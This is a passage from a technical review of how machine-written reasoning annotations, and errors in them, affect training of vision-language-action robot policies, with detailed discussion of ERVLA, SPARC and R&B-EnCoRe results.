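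But the mathematics model already scored 56.7% before any of this training, so false arithmetic could not easily erase its existing ability. The robot student that Chen and colleagues used scored 0% on both sets of tasks. Its training data had to supply facts about the environment as well as a way of reasoning, and the mathematics results provide little evidence about whether false text can supply those facts.

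The maze models also received the entire maze as input, so they still had everything they needed if a trace was irrelevant. A robot's camera shows only part of its current surroundings, and the robot has to rely on memory for what it did earlier. When Chen and colleagues removed the student's own reflection from its memory, success on unseen tasks before RL fell from 47% to 40% on household tasks and from 32.3% to 29.2% on arm control. At least some of the text therefore did more than set a pattern, and an error in it could leave the student with no other record to rely on.

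The results from Kim and colleagues also suggest that robot policies respond to what a label describes. All four kinds of label were short, fluent descriptions of the same clips, yet they helped on different tasks. In one example, a policy trained only on task instructions put almost all of its attention within the prompt on a marker that opens the text. After training on movement labels, the policy's attention spread to words such as "push" and "oven door". Kim and colleagues did not compare true labels with false ones on the same subject, so the results do not establish whether a label has to be true.

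In traces for arm control, an object's coordinates may be the closest parallel to the digits in the mathematics experiment. They are useful because the next movement depends on them. If they are wrong in the training data, the student has to learn to ignore them and find the object from the image alone, which is the skill the text was supposed to teach. An imprecise reason for going to the sink is easier to tolerate, so annotating first and correcting later suits plans better than positions.

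## The case for training only on checked annotations

The case for strict checking is also strongest for position labels. If a frame has no label for the position of a plate, the student still learns from the image and the recorded action, whereas with a wrong label it also learns the mistake. On this view, a developer should leave a label out unless it comes from a measurement or has passed a test, even if that means discarding much of what an annotator could write.

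The most detailed evidence comes from *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026). Researchers at Tsinghua University, Xiaomi Robotics and several other institutions annotated 978,743 trajectories from five public datasets, totaling 226.3 million samples and 2,592.5 hours of robot activity, and used them to train a VLA called ERVLA. Software wrote all the labels, so "checked" here means that a program computed a label from the robot's own records or filtered it by rules, not that a person read it.

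### When similar images get different labels

Two camera frames taken a fraction of a second apart can look almost identical, but an object detector that processes each frame separately may put the left edge of a plate at 395 in one and 412 in the next, on a scale where the image is 1,000 units wide. The ERVLA researchers use the term *CoT contamination* for the harm done when dense, inaccurate labels give the student inconsistent targets for similar observations. Their main examples are jittering boxes and drifting gripper coordinates.

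Suppose the student cannot tell the frames apart, so that they amount to one input x. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the average of −log π(z | x), but the average cannot fall below

H(z | x) = −Σ p(z | x) log p(z | x),

where p(z | x) is the share of these frames that carry label z. If all the frames have the same label, this minimum is zero. If the labels disagree, some loss remains however long training lasts, and each update pulls the student towards a different arbitrary number. A student that writes its trace before acting then has a second problem, because its action depends on whichever number it happens to write:

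P(a | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(a | x, z), summed over the possible labels z.

Random errors average out only if there are few possible answers, such as "on the counter" and "in the hand". But a box is four numbers between 0 and 1,000, and two frames rarely have exactly the same box, so there may be no common answer to learn.

This definition concerns disagreement between labels rather than falsehood. A detector that always placed the plate 20 units too far to the left would give the student a wrong but learnable target. GPT-4o's tendency to describe a held plate as lying on the counter is closer to that kind of error. Experiments on contamination are therefore better evidence about inconsistent coordinates than about false sentences.

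### What each kind of label did

The researchers compared the parts of a trace by training Qwen3-VL-4B, a four-billion-parameter VLM, to write one or more of them and then the action. They tested it on VLABench, a simulated manipulation benchmark with one track of familiar tasks and four that vary the objects, the textures or the kind of understanding a task needs. The coordinates in the VLABench training data came from replaying the simulator, so they were close to the true values.

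Some students first trained on Bridge V2, a set of real-robot recordings with less reliable coordinates. Another group did the same, but with reasoning dropout on half of the examples. The first row below shows success rates without any trace, averaged over the five tracks. The other rows show the change from that row in percentage points.

| Parts of the trace | VLABench only | Bridge first | Bridge first, with dropout |
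|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Current sub-task | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Reasons for the sub-task | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement in words | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Future path of the gripper in the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Current position of the gripper in the image | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Boxes around objects | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
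| Movement and reasons | +5.2 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
| Sub-task, movement and future path | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| All eight parts | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Training on Bridge without traces raised success from 19.0% to 25.2%. Training on Bridge with box labels raised it to only 19.1%, so the labels cancelled nearly all the benefit of the extra robot data. The student later trained on accurate boxes in the VLABench stage, but this did not recover the lost performance. This result is evidence against annotating first and correcting later, at least if the correction is more supervised fine-tuning.

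The results for longer traces support the same conclusion. With accurate coordinates, all eight parts did slightly better than the combination of sub-task, movement and path, but after training on Bridge, the shorter combination did better. Leaving out the boxes and gripper positions apparently did not hurt performance once they had become unreliable.

Dropout reduced the loss caused by gripper positions to 0.8 points and the loss caused by boxes to 1.0. This may be partly because the student saw fewer noisy labels. But by default, ERVLA's benchmark results come from models that do not have to write a trace before acting. If that was also true here, the dropout students avoided basing their actions on incorrect coordinates of their own. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

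Noise probably doesn't fully explain why the gripper-position labels didn't help, either. The researchers blame detector-generated labels, but according to their appendix, the pipeline computes gripper positions from camera geometry. It computes the gripper's future path from the same geometry, and the path labels helped. The pipeline does skip near-duplicate points when it builds a path, which removes some jitter. But a path also shows where the gripper will go next, which the action depends on. The current position contains much less of that information, and even accurate positions in the VLABench data did not help.

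The paper has no error bars for these results. All the success rates are multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with 500 attempts per track. If so, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of a little over one point, and chance could explain the losses from goals, plans and reasons, but not those from boxes and gripper positions.

The results are also strangely uniform across tracks. On all five, adding the goal lowered success by exactly 1.2 points, and adding gripper positions after Bridge lowered it by exactly 5.6 points. Separate measurements would normally vary more than that, and the paper doesn't explain why these didn't. In another experiment in the paper, the same VLM trained on VLABench without traces averaged 24.4% instead of 19.0%. The training schedules may have differed, but this 5.4-point gap is nearly as large as the loss from the boxes.

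### Adding more annotated data

The researchers next added more sources of annotated robot data. They used every part of the trace and reasoning dropout throughout. LIBERO is an easier simulated benchmark, and the second column is for its longest tasks.

| Annotated data before benchmark training | LIBERO, long tasks | VLABench, familiar tasks | VLABench, all tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 38.0% | 28.1% |
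| Bridge | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Bridge and Fractal | −0.8 | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| Bridge, Fractal and MolmoAct | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Bridge, Fractal, MolmoAct and DROID | −2.4 | −3.6 | −3.1 |

With four sources, the student did worse on every track than a student with no extra data. The ERVLA researchers attribute this to the student's design. Because the student writes the trace and the action as one stretch of text, errors in the trace disturb the action that follows. Dropout did not prevent the decline.

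However, the researchers did not report control results for the same four datasets without traces. The datasets come from different robots, cameras and rooms, and mixing them could have worsened the performance of a student model of this kind even without annotations. The results show that more annotated data can make a policy worse, but not that the annotations were the cause.

ERVLA generates actions without first writing a trace. A separate module produces continuous movements directly from the VLM's internal representations. During training, the VLM learns to write traces on about half of its examples, and an extra branch makes it propose five possible movements and estimate the error of each. With this design, success rose steadily as the researchers added more annotated data.

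On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and other conditions, ERVLA succeeded in 86.9% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for a version without reasoning supervision. On VLABench the figures were 53.2% and 40.9%. When the researchers kept the traces but removed the branch that proposes movements, success on LIBERO-Plus fell to 61.9%, so the architecture mattered at least as much as the traces.

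These gains from reasoning supervision are large, but the comparison was between training with traces and training without them. It did not include unfiltered traces, so it does not measure how much the checking added. Developers who prefer to annotate first could also cite the result as support, since software labelled nearly a million trajectories and the traces still helped.

On real robots, ERVLA had a much smaller advantage over a strong competitor, π0.5. Over 100 attempts each, ERVLA succeeded in 55% and π0.5 in 53%. ERVLA's largest lead, 42% to 31%, was on indirect instructions such as "put away the object that is not a fruit". Each model made only 25 attempts at these, so the difference is about three attempts.

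### How the pipeline makes labels agree

The pipeline that produced ERVLA's data takes as much as possible from the robot's own records. It first looks for boundaries between sub-tasks at points where the gripper opens or closes, the arm pauses, or the robot goes from approaching an object to handling it.

A large VLM, Qwen3.5-397B, then receives the instruction, selected images and the proposed boundaries. It writes one goal and one list of sub-tasks for the whole trajectory, which every frame uses. In a long sub-task, it writes detailed reasons only for certain anchor frames, and neighbouring frames reuse the text. This should prevent mistakes like GPT-4o's with the star, where a plan rewritten at every step lagged behind the robot. But a mistake in the shared plan now affects every frame.

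The movement text comes from arithmetic. If p(t) is the gripper's position at time t, the pipeline computes

Δp = p(t + K) − p(t)

for a short horizon of K steps, and shortens the horizon if it would cross into the next sub-task. It puts into words only the components that exceed a small threshold, which leaves out trembling and tiny corrections. One resulting label reads "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open". Apart from sensor error, such a label is true by construction.

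For the gripper's position in the image, the pipeline uses camera geometry where the dataset includes a calibrated external camera. Let X, Y and Z be the gripper's coordinates relative to the camera, with Z the distance in front of it. The gripper then appears at pixel

u = f₁ · X/Z + c₁, v = f₂ · Y/Z + c₂,

where f₁ and f₂ are the camera's focal lengths in pixels and (c₁, c₂) is the point where its optical axis meets the image. This works even when something hides the gripper from view, which would defeat a detector. The pipeline stores no position if Z is not positive or the pixel lies outside the image. A calibration error, however, would shift every label from that camera.

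Objects have no position sensors, so their boxes still come from a detector called LLMDet. The pipeline limits the detector's search to a short list of likely objects for each trajectory and stores boxes only on key frames or at fixed intervals. It omits a box when the detection is unreliable. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* states that "missing uncertain grounding is less harmful than imposing inconsistent spatial labels".

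Further filters remove gripper positions that jump unrealistically between frames, boxes that are tiny or keep changing category, and text that is empty or inconsistent with the observations. The researchers do not explain how the pipeline detects inconsistent text, nor do they report how many labels the filters removed or how accurate the remaining ones are.

They also did not test these remedies one at a time, for example by comparing sparse boxes with dense ones. Their claim about missing labels therefore rests mainly on the earlier result that students without boxes did better than students with unreliable boxes.

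The strictest checks apply to geometry, while the plans and reasons depend mostly on one VLM being right. This is partly unavoidable. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) points out that there is "no oracle to verify if a thought effectively informs a movement".

### Testing the object detector

*SPARC* (2026), from Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, NVIDIA and Robotics Institute Germany, provides independent evidence about LLMDet, the same detector. People had drawn a box around the object the robot handled in 1,256 test demonstrations. LLMDet's highest-confidence box was on the right object in only 58.1% of them. A detector's confidence reflects how much something looks like a plate, so it can't be used to tell which of two plates on a table the robot picked up.

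The rest of the recording can often show whether a label is correct. *SPARC* combines the detector's confidence with evidence that the object was near the gripper and moved while the gripper was closed, and it penalises boxes that cover the robot. This raised accuracy to 80.2%. The method also gives each label a reliability score, so developers can decide how many errors to accept. With a target of 95% correct labels, it kept 167,000 of 280,000 trajectories, compared with 30,000 when using the detector's confidence alone.

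Such a check takes about five seconds per trajectory, so one processor could score all 280,000 in roughly 390 hours. But even at 95% precision, around 8,000 of the retained trajectories would have a wrong label, and the developers would discard 113,000 others. The discarded trajectories may show the more difficult scenes, since the method was less accurate when it could not detect the gripper closing.

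Policies trained on the *SPARC* labels did better on real robots in cluttered scenes than policies trained on labels from a detector alone. This tests the effect of label accuracy more directly than ERVLA's ablations do, because it compares better and worse versions of the same kind of label. ERVLA's pipeline looks for all the relevant objects, not just the one the robot handles, so its error rate may differ from 41.9%. Still, the *SPARC* result makes it plausible that inaccurate boxes hurt performance in the Bridge experiment.

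### Scene descriptions written by rules

Chen and colleagues provide the other main piece of evidence for grounded text. For arm control, they replaced the VLM's scene descriptions with sentences that a short program wrote from the simulator's data. The program lists the objects and reads the colour of each as three numbers for red, green and blue. It then picks the closest colour from a fixed list, using

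colour(s) = argmin ‖rgb(s) − rgb(c)‖ over the named colours c.

It combines the colour and object type, then adds the coordinates, giving phrases such as "an orange star at [57, 74, 17]". Finally, it joins the phrases from left to right.

To measure the effect, they trained one student on the raw trajectories, one on the same trajectories with these descriptions, and one on trajectories that also had GPT-4o's reflections and plans. None of the three had been trained with RL.

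| Training data | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectories | 25.0% | 7.3% |
| With rule-written descriptions | 39.6% | 22.9% |
| With rule-written descriptions and GPT-4o's reasoning | 41.4% | 26.1% |

On unseen tasks, the descriptions, which no language model wrote, accounted for 15.6 of the 18.8 points gained. GPT-4o's reasoning added the other 3.2, which is about three tasks out of roughly 100 and could easily be chance.

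The descriptions helped the student match objects to their coordinates. The student's prompt already lists the coordinates, but it labels the objects "object 1", "object 2" and so on. To pick up the star, the student has to work out which entry is the star. The rule-written sentence gives this match at every step, whereas in the printed raw example a description appears only at the first step, where the demonstrator made its plan.

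Even these descriptions have some jitter. In the printed example, the silver container stays in place while the robot fetches the star, but its second coordinate changes from 43 to 46 to 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The ERVLA researchers warn about jitter like this, yet the descriptions helped, probably because the student can copy the same numbers from its prompt. In the ERVLA experiment, the student had to produce coordinates from the image alone. Inconsistent labels probably do the most harm when nothing in the input explains why they differ.

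Chen and colleagues changed several things at once in this comparison. The descriptions were accurate, but they were also more frequent than those in the raw data, and they gave the student more text to learn from. With the reasoning included, the average output grew from 104.4 to 284.2 tokens. Testing the effect of accuracy alone would require another student trained on GPT-4o's own, less accurate descriptions at every step, and they publish no success rate for such a student.

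### Whether false prose does the same harm

None of these experiments shows that false sentences damage a student the way bad coordinates do. In the ERVLA results, goals, plans and reasons on their own lowered scores by about a point or less, and reasons added about a point when combined with movement text. Nobody counted the errors in such text, so these results could mean that the errors are harmless or that there were few of them.

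The GPT-4o reflections and plans in Chen and colleagues' data contained some errors, including a plan to open the gripper at the moment it closed. Adding these reflections and plans to accurate descriptions did not lower the success rate. They might have helped more without the errors, but the experiment did not test a corrected version.

Accurate traces also did not always help. The ERVLA researchers trained nine VLMs on VLABench with and without traces whose coordinates came from the simulator. With traces, the largest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved from an average of 18.0% to 30.0%, but PaliGemma-2-3B, the weakest on general vision tests, fell from 19.5% to 14.0%. Even when the coordinates are right, learning to write long traces may take up capacity that a weak model needs for the actions.

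Averages can also hide differences between tasks. Kim and colleagues found that the best type of label depended on the basic movement involved, so a part of the trace that helps little on average in the ERVLA results could still help with some tasks.

A direct test would hold the amount of text constant within each comparison. Developers could take one set of machine-written traces in a simulator and use a program to find sentences that contradict the simulator's record. One student model would train on the original traces and another on the same traces with only those sentences corrected. A third would train with the faulty traces removed, and a fourth with an equal number removed at random. Comparing the first two students would show how much harm the false sentences do, and comparing the last two would show whether removing faulty traces is better than removing the same number at random.

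## The case for keeping the traces that predict the action

A test like that checks each sentence against a record of the world, such as a simulator's record of where a plate is. Such a record can't show whether "the plate is in the way" was the right thing to think before moving left. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, Ganai, Luo and colleagues therefore judge a trace by whether it makes the expert's recorded action easier to predict, and they tend to keep the traces that do.

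The R&B-EnCoRe paper describes a circular problem in which a developer needs a good policy to find out which reasoning helps, but needs good reasoning to train that policy. The method uses a first version of the student to score the traces that will train the second. It requires no rewards, outside checks or new human labels.

### How the selection works

C is the context (the instruction and the current image), A is the recorded action, and Z is a trace. For a robot arm, a trace can contain up to seven kinds of text: a plan, a list of visible objects, the current sub-task, the reason for that sub-task, a description of the movement, the reason for the movement, and the gripper's position in the image. The method has seven steps.

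1. An annotator writes a text of each kind for every recorded step.
2. A program combines these texts into M different traces per step, leaving out each piece with probability d.
3. One model trains on the traces in two ways. About half the time it receives C and learns to write Z and then A, as a student must when it acts. This gives the forward probability p(Z, A | C). The rest of the time it receives C and A and learns to write Z, as an annotator does in hindsight. This gives q(Z | C, A).
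4. For each recorded step, the model writes K new traces in its hindsight mode.
5. A program gives each one the weight w(Z) = p(Z, A | C) / q(Z | C, A).
6. The program picks one of the K traces at random, with chances proportional to the weights.
7. The developers train a fresh copy of the base model on the chosen traces and the recorded actions.

The final training set therefore contains new text from the student's own model, not the annotator's original sentences. In one experiment, that model had only a billion parameters.

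The forward probability is the chance of writing the trace multiplied by the chance of choosing the action after it, so the weight is also

w(Z) = p(Z | C) · p(A | C, Z) / q(Z | C, A).

In the earlier kitchen example, the demonstrator opens the third of four closed drawers to get a knife. Suppose a fork handle now sticks out of that drawer, and the model proposes three traces. The probabilities are invented and far larger than those of real texts, but only their ratios matter.

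| Trace | Chance of writing it without seeing the action | Chance of the right action after it | Chance of writing it in hindsight | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A fork is sticking out of the third drawer, so the cutlery is there." | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 73% |
| "The drawers are white." | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% |
| "People keep knives in the third drawer." | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2% |

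If the program weighted traces only by how well they predict the action, it would choose the third one 56% of the time, because that trace nearly states the answer. The weight also includes the ratio p(Z | C) / q(Z | C, A), which is the probability that the model writes a trace without seeing the action, divided by the probability that it writes the same trace after seeing it. This ratio is 1/2 for the fork, 1 for the white drawers and 1/90 for the supposed rule about knives, which a student that cannot see the action would hardly ever write.

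The hindsight mode proposes the third trace more than twice as often as the first, and dividing by q also corrects for this uneven sampling. With many candidates, q cancels out and the chosen traces follow p(Z | C) · p(A | C, Z), as an ideal annotator's traces would.

### What the weights measure

If the hindsight mode followed Bayes' rule exactly, every trace would have the same weight, p(A | C), and the selection would change nothing. The method depends on a mismatch between the two modes, which comes largely from the random dropping. The program drops pieces regardless of the action, so the hindsight mode learns to include each kind of text at the same rate whether or not it helps predict the action. But the forward mode may predict the action better with some kinds than with others.

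Ganai and colleagues call this difference the information benefit. For a kind of text R, it is

ΔI(R) = D(expert ‖ model without R) − D(expert ‖ model with R),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for the next action are from the expert's. They prove that the weights estimate this quantity. With many candidates, the log-odds of finding R in a selected trace are, on average,

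ΔI(R) + log((1 − d) / d).

A kind of text that makes no difference would thus remain in 80% of the traces with d = 0.2 and in half of them with d = 0.5.

The proof assumes that both modes include R at the rate 1 − d regardless of the action, and the measured rates in one experiment were close to 0.8. But the information benefit of every R would be zero for a model that had learned the training distribution perfectly, because random dropping makes the presence of a piece independent of the action. A positive benefit therefore means the text helps this particular, imperfect model, and a larger student or one with better vision might benefit from different text.

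### What selection gained

Ganai and colleagues compared four student models in each setting: one trained without reasoning, one on every piece of reasoning, one on randomly chosen pieces and one on the selected traces. Their largest manipulation tests used LIBERO-90 in simulation and a real WidowX arm. The student controlling the arm was OpenVLA, trained on the annotations that Gemini had helped write for the 2024 embodied chain-of-thought policy.

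| Test | No reasoning | Every piece | Random pieces | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, object lists only | 75.9% | 76.1% | 77.0% | 80.3% |
| Simulation, seven kinds of text | 75.9% | 78.6% | 76.5% | 79.5% |
| Real arm, familiar tasks | 61.5% | 89.7% | 74.4% | 89.7% |
| Real arm, new objects | 43.6% | 35.9% | 53.8% | 74.4% |
| Real arm, distracting objects | 53.8% | 64.1% | 56.4% | 76.9% |
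| Real arm, all nine tasks | 53.0% | 63.2% | 61.5% | 80.3% |

The simulated students made 20 attempts at each of 90 tasks, so the 0.9-point lead with seven kinds of text could easily be chance. Selection still cut the average output by about half, from 256.8 tokens to 129.3. The 4.2-point gain from choosing among objects is more convincing.

Those object lists came from the simulator, so even the full list was accurate, and selection changed only its relevance. With the full list, 0.03% of traces named only objects that also appeared in a separate set of plans and movement descriptions. After selection, 25% did. This experiment shows that leaving out true but irrelevant text can help, but it provides no evidence about false text.

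On the real arm, each student made 117 attempts and acted without writing a trace. The student trained on the selected traces succeeded 94 times, compared with 74 for the student trained on every piece, and the whole gain came from attempts with new objects and distractions. However, the student trained on every piece needed extra training on examples without reasoning before it could act without writing a trace, and this may have weakened its ability to generalise.

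The paper's headline gain of 28% in manipulation is a relative increase, not a difference in percentage points. It matches the result of a much smaller test in which two students wrote their traces before acting. The selected traces led to 23 successes in 26 attempts, compared with 18 for the other student. The larger test showed a 27% gain. Shorter traces also cut the time per step from over five seconds to about three, which helped because grasped objects often slipped while the robot waited for its next action.

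In the navigation test, a 30-billion-parameter VLM marked a path on a photograph for a person, a wheeled robot, a bicycle or a four-legged robot. No robot followed these paths. They were scored against an expert's path, with 100 for a match and 0 for a straight line up the middle of the photograph. Selecting traces that predict the action roughly doubled the combined score, from 19.6 to 39.4.

The same VLM had written the reasoning from an image with the correct path drawn on it, and its prompt included the instruction "Do not explicitly refer to the trajectory". This instruction hid the source of the reasoning from later readers, but the path could still influence the text. Traces like the one about knives are a real risk, and the weight should reduce their number.

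The driving test used recorded scenes, and the model predicted the car's path for the next three seconds. The collision rate was 0.49% without reasoning, 0.38% with every piece, 0.35% with pieces dropped at random and 0.30% with selected traces. The reported 21% reduction is the drop from 0.38% to 0.30%, or 0.08 percentage points, and random dropping alone achieved more than a third of it. Taking more candidates per step helped up to about 16, but the robot-arm and navigation experiments used only four or eight.

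In simulation, the selected traces included movements, gripper positions and sub-tasks more often than the longer explanations, and included object lists only 20% of the time. This partly agrees with the ERVLA experiments, where movement text helped and object boxes and reasons on their own did not. The mix differed in the real arm's data, especially for objects and explanations.

Movement text such as "move left and down" predicts the action because it nearly restates it. The forward model must also predict that text from the image, so the restatement gets a high weight only if it splits a hard prediction into easier ones. But a developer who wants reasons may still end up with mostly descriptions of movements.

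Part of the benefit could also come from shorter traces. The student trained on random pieces still wrote 256.6 tokens per step in simulation, about twice as many as the student trained on selected traces. A comparison with random traces of the same length would show how much of the benefit came from the choice of text.

### Why traces help a robot that does not write them

The real-arm results raise the question of how text can improve a policy that never writes any. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues had investigated this in May 2025 with a set of training recipes called ECoT-Lite. They considered three explanations: learning to write traces could improve the model's internal representation of the scene, traces could make early learning easier, or the extra tokens could simply give the model more computation.

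R&B-EnCoRe borrowed reasoning dropout for a different purpose, to produce varied candidates for selection. In its version, a program removes a random number of pieces from each annotated example, from none to all of them.

The other recipes help distinguish between the three explanations. In one, the student first learns to write reasoning, then learns actions. In another, it learns both at once but from separate examples. A "scaffolding" student reads traces during training but never learns to write them, and another group of students receives only meaningless filler tokens. The simulation results below are averages over three versions of LIBERO-90, two of which place objects in unfamiliar positions.

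| Training | Writes a trace when acting? | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full traces | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning first, actions afterwards | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding | No | 70.3% | Not tested |
| Reasoning and actions in separate examples | No | 69.3% | Not tested |
| 100 filler tokens | No | 63.9% | Not tested |

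Each simulated figure comes from 13,500 attempts and has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Filler tokens made the student worse, so extra computation does not explain the benefit, at least for this one-billion-parameter model. Scaffolding helped a little, but the larger gains required the student to learn to write the text, which supports the explanation based on representations. The student that learned reasoning first also had 50% more training steps in simulation, so its 5.4-point gain may slightly overstate the benefit.

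These results fit the idea behind R&B-EnCoRe. If writing a trace affects what a model attends to in an image, a list of irrelevant objects could direct its attention to the wrong things, even if the list is accurate.

Earlier results also make the simulated gains from selecting traces look less impressive. On the standard version of LIBERO-90, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues reached 82.0% without reasoning and 90.8% with full traces. Ganai and colleagues, using a model of the same size and design, reached only 79.5% with their selected traces. They explain that the earlier code and detailed settings were not public when they ran their experiments. Selection might add less to a better-trained model that already gains almost nine points from full traces.

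Whether the robot should also write its reasoning while acting seems to depend on how varied the tasks are. Doing so made no difference in simulation, where the plans and object names for each task hardly change and are easy to memorise. On the real arm, the dropout policy's success rate was 17 points lower with its reasoning switched off. It picked up wrong objects or hit obstacles, and a written box or movement might have prevented some of these failures.

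The dropout tested on the real arm was partly accidental. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues noticed that many steps in the 2024 annotations had no reasoning, so the policy released with them could already act without a trace. They tested that policy without retraining it. A policy trained with deliberate dropout on the same data might have done better.

Later work differs on whether the policy can produce reasoning text when it acts. Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained policies that learn from written thoughts and can leave them out when acting. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) similarly uses dropout so that its model can skip some of the text when speed matters. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) never conditions the action on the text. During training, an extra branch pulls the model's representation of each action towards that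 of a sentence about the current phase of the task, and the developers then discard the branch.

*R^3* (2026), by contrast, reports that reasoning at run time improves generalisation more than using the same kind of text only as a training signal. Its VLM writes instructions for a separate low-level policy that does not change during training, so the text affects the robot's actions more directly than in a model that can learn to ignore it. Together with the real-arm results, this suggests that run-time reasoning is worthwhile mainly for unfamiliar tasks, where a student cannot rely on what it has memorised.

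### What the weight leaves out

No part of w measures whether a sentence is true. Suppose a robot holds a pepper above a basket and the recorded action opens the gripper. The model might write "The pepper is above the basket, so let go", which is true, or "The pepper is in the basket, so let go", which is false. Both might lead to the right action with probability 0.8.

If the annotator usually made the mistake, the model will have learned it too. Say it writes the false trace with probability 0.06 and the true one with probability 0.02, in both forward and hindsight mode. Then

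w(false) = 0.06 × 0.8 / 0.06 = 0.8 and w(true) = 0.02 × 0.8 / 0.02 = 0.8.

The weights are equal, but the model proposes the false trace three times as often, so it will appear about three times as often in the new training set. Selection therefore leaves the annotator's bias unchanged. More candidates per step would not help, because they would only bring the ratio closer to three to one.

This method could catch only some of GPT-4o's errors in the household and arm-control data. The plan to open the gripper just as it closed would make the action harder to predict, so it should receive a low weight. The misplaced plate had no bearing on the next action, so that error would probably remain whenever the rest of the trace helped predict the action. The argument for picking up the spoon with a full hand predicts the recorded mistake very well, so the method would give it a high weight.

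That last case shows how much the method relies on the demonstrator. It treats every recorded action as correct, so a trace that justifies a mistake gets credit for predicting it. Such mistakes may not be rare. Before training, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues replayed the 4,500 LIBERO-90 demonstrations and removed the 583 (13%) that failed. Some may have failed only because the simulator did not reproduce the original run exactly, but a developer who skips this check would be selecting the traces that best explain the failed demonstrations.

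Ganai and colleagues argue that the method depends more on the variety of text than on the quality of each kind. An article from Stanford AI Lab repeats this point and says that in driving the method gave less weight to "hallucinated" past experience. But those passages were suggested paths from supposedly similar scenes, so the method may have given them less weight because they predicted the car's path badly. No experiment made one kind of text less accurate while holding the others fixed.

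The closest test added descriptions of the weather, which is usually irrelevant to the path, to the navigation traces. After selection, weather remained in about 37% of the traces, a lower share than any other kind of description. However, random dropping with d = 0.5 would have left it in half the traces, so selection removed only about a quarter of the weather descriptions that would have remained by chance. This is partly because the program must choose one of its K candidates even if all of them are poor, and K was only four.

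An example from the simulation shows the kind of error that selection can miss. The task is to open the top drawer of a cabinet. The student trained on selected traces plans to move to the cabinet, grasp it, "move the cabinet to the drawer" and open the drawer. The first step is right, and at the start of the attempt it is the only one that affects the next action. The rest of the plan lowers the trace's weight very little if the model has learned to write it routinely.

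Selecting predictive traces also does not ensure that the new student will use them. R&B-EnCoRe ends with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) argues that such training cannot by itself guarantee that the text influences the action. If the text does influence the action, false sentences become more dangerous, since *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found that wrong text in a trace can corrupt a robot's behaviour. However, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues print several traces from successful attempts that contain wrong or invented features, so an error evidently does not always harm the attempt. A method that scores traces only by how well they predict the recorded action does not penalise such an error.

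## How an annotation error reaches the robot's behaviour

An error that gets past every filter may still do no harm. Developers who annotate first and correct later expect errors to fade during training, while those who insist on checked labels expect them to accumulate. Both can happen, because an error can spread in five ways: from labels into the student's weights, from a trace into the next action, from one step to the next, from fine-tuning into reinforcement learning, and from one dataset to another. How long it lasts depends mostly on whether anything contradicts it as it spreads.

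### Learning a wrong description

Suppose that 80% of the training traces for held plates wrongly describe the plate as on the counter, 20% correctly describe it as in the robot's hand, and the student cannot tell the images apart. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the student's probabilities for the two descriptions towards 80% and 20%. If the student then always writes its most likely sentence, it will be wrong every time. If the proportions were reversed, it would never write the false sentence, so always choosing the most likely sentence removes occasional annotation errors but amplifies habitual ones.

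GPT-4o misplaced the held object in four of the five relevant traces of the plate task, but the student trained on such data doesn't repeat the mistake in the few printed examples. Before any RL, it described a spray bottle as "being held above" an open cabinet and a watering can as being held in front of a lamp. Two cases are weak evidence, and Chen and colleagues chose them to illustrate other points, but they suggest that GPT-4o made the mistake less often than the plate task implies, or that the student could tell a held object from one on a surface.

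Chen and colleagues also kept the image-processing part of the student fixed during fine-tuning. False descriptions could therefore change how the student described an image, but not the visual features it used to do so. Developers who train the whole model take a larger risk, because false descriptions could change those features too.

The strongest evidence of damage concerns position labels. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* attributes part of the failure to scale to noise in these labels.

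### From trace to action

When a student model generates a reasoning trace before it acts, a false trace can change the action even if the image and instruction are clear. Researchers can measure this effect by replacing the trace and keeping everything else the same.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes its reasoning as plain text. Corrupting the policy's instruction lowered its success rate. Replacing its trace with the one it wrote for the correct instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, even though the instruction stayed corrupted. Across forty simulated tasks, corrupting the trace lowered success most where language alone determined the goal.

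Smaller edits to the same model's traces had much less predictable effects. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reversed single statements, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", and this changed the gripper's behaviour in 18.8% of short action sequences. Deleting the trace changed it in 18.6%, and replacing the trace with gibberish changed it in 22.2%. The reversed word moved the robot's approach to the object by only 0.1 mm. The policy's actions depended on the text, but reversing a statement did not reliably reverse the action.

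The two results are consistent if a trace matters most when it supplies information the other inputs lack. In the first experiment, the replacement trace was the only source of the correct goal. In the second, the policy still had a correct instruction and an image of the gripper. If so, a trace that names the wrong object is dangerous, while GPT-4o's error of writing "open the gripper" as the gripper closes is fairly harmless.

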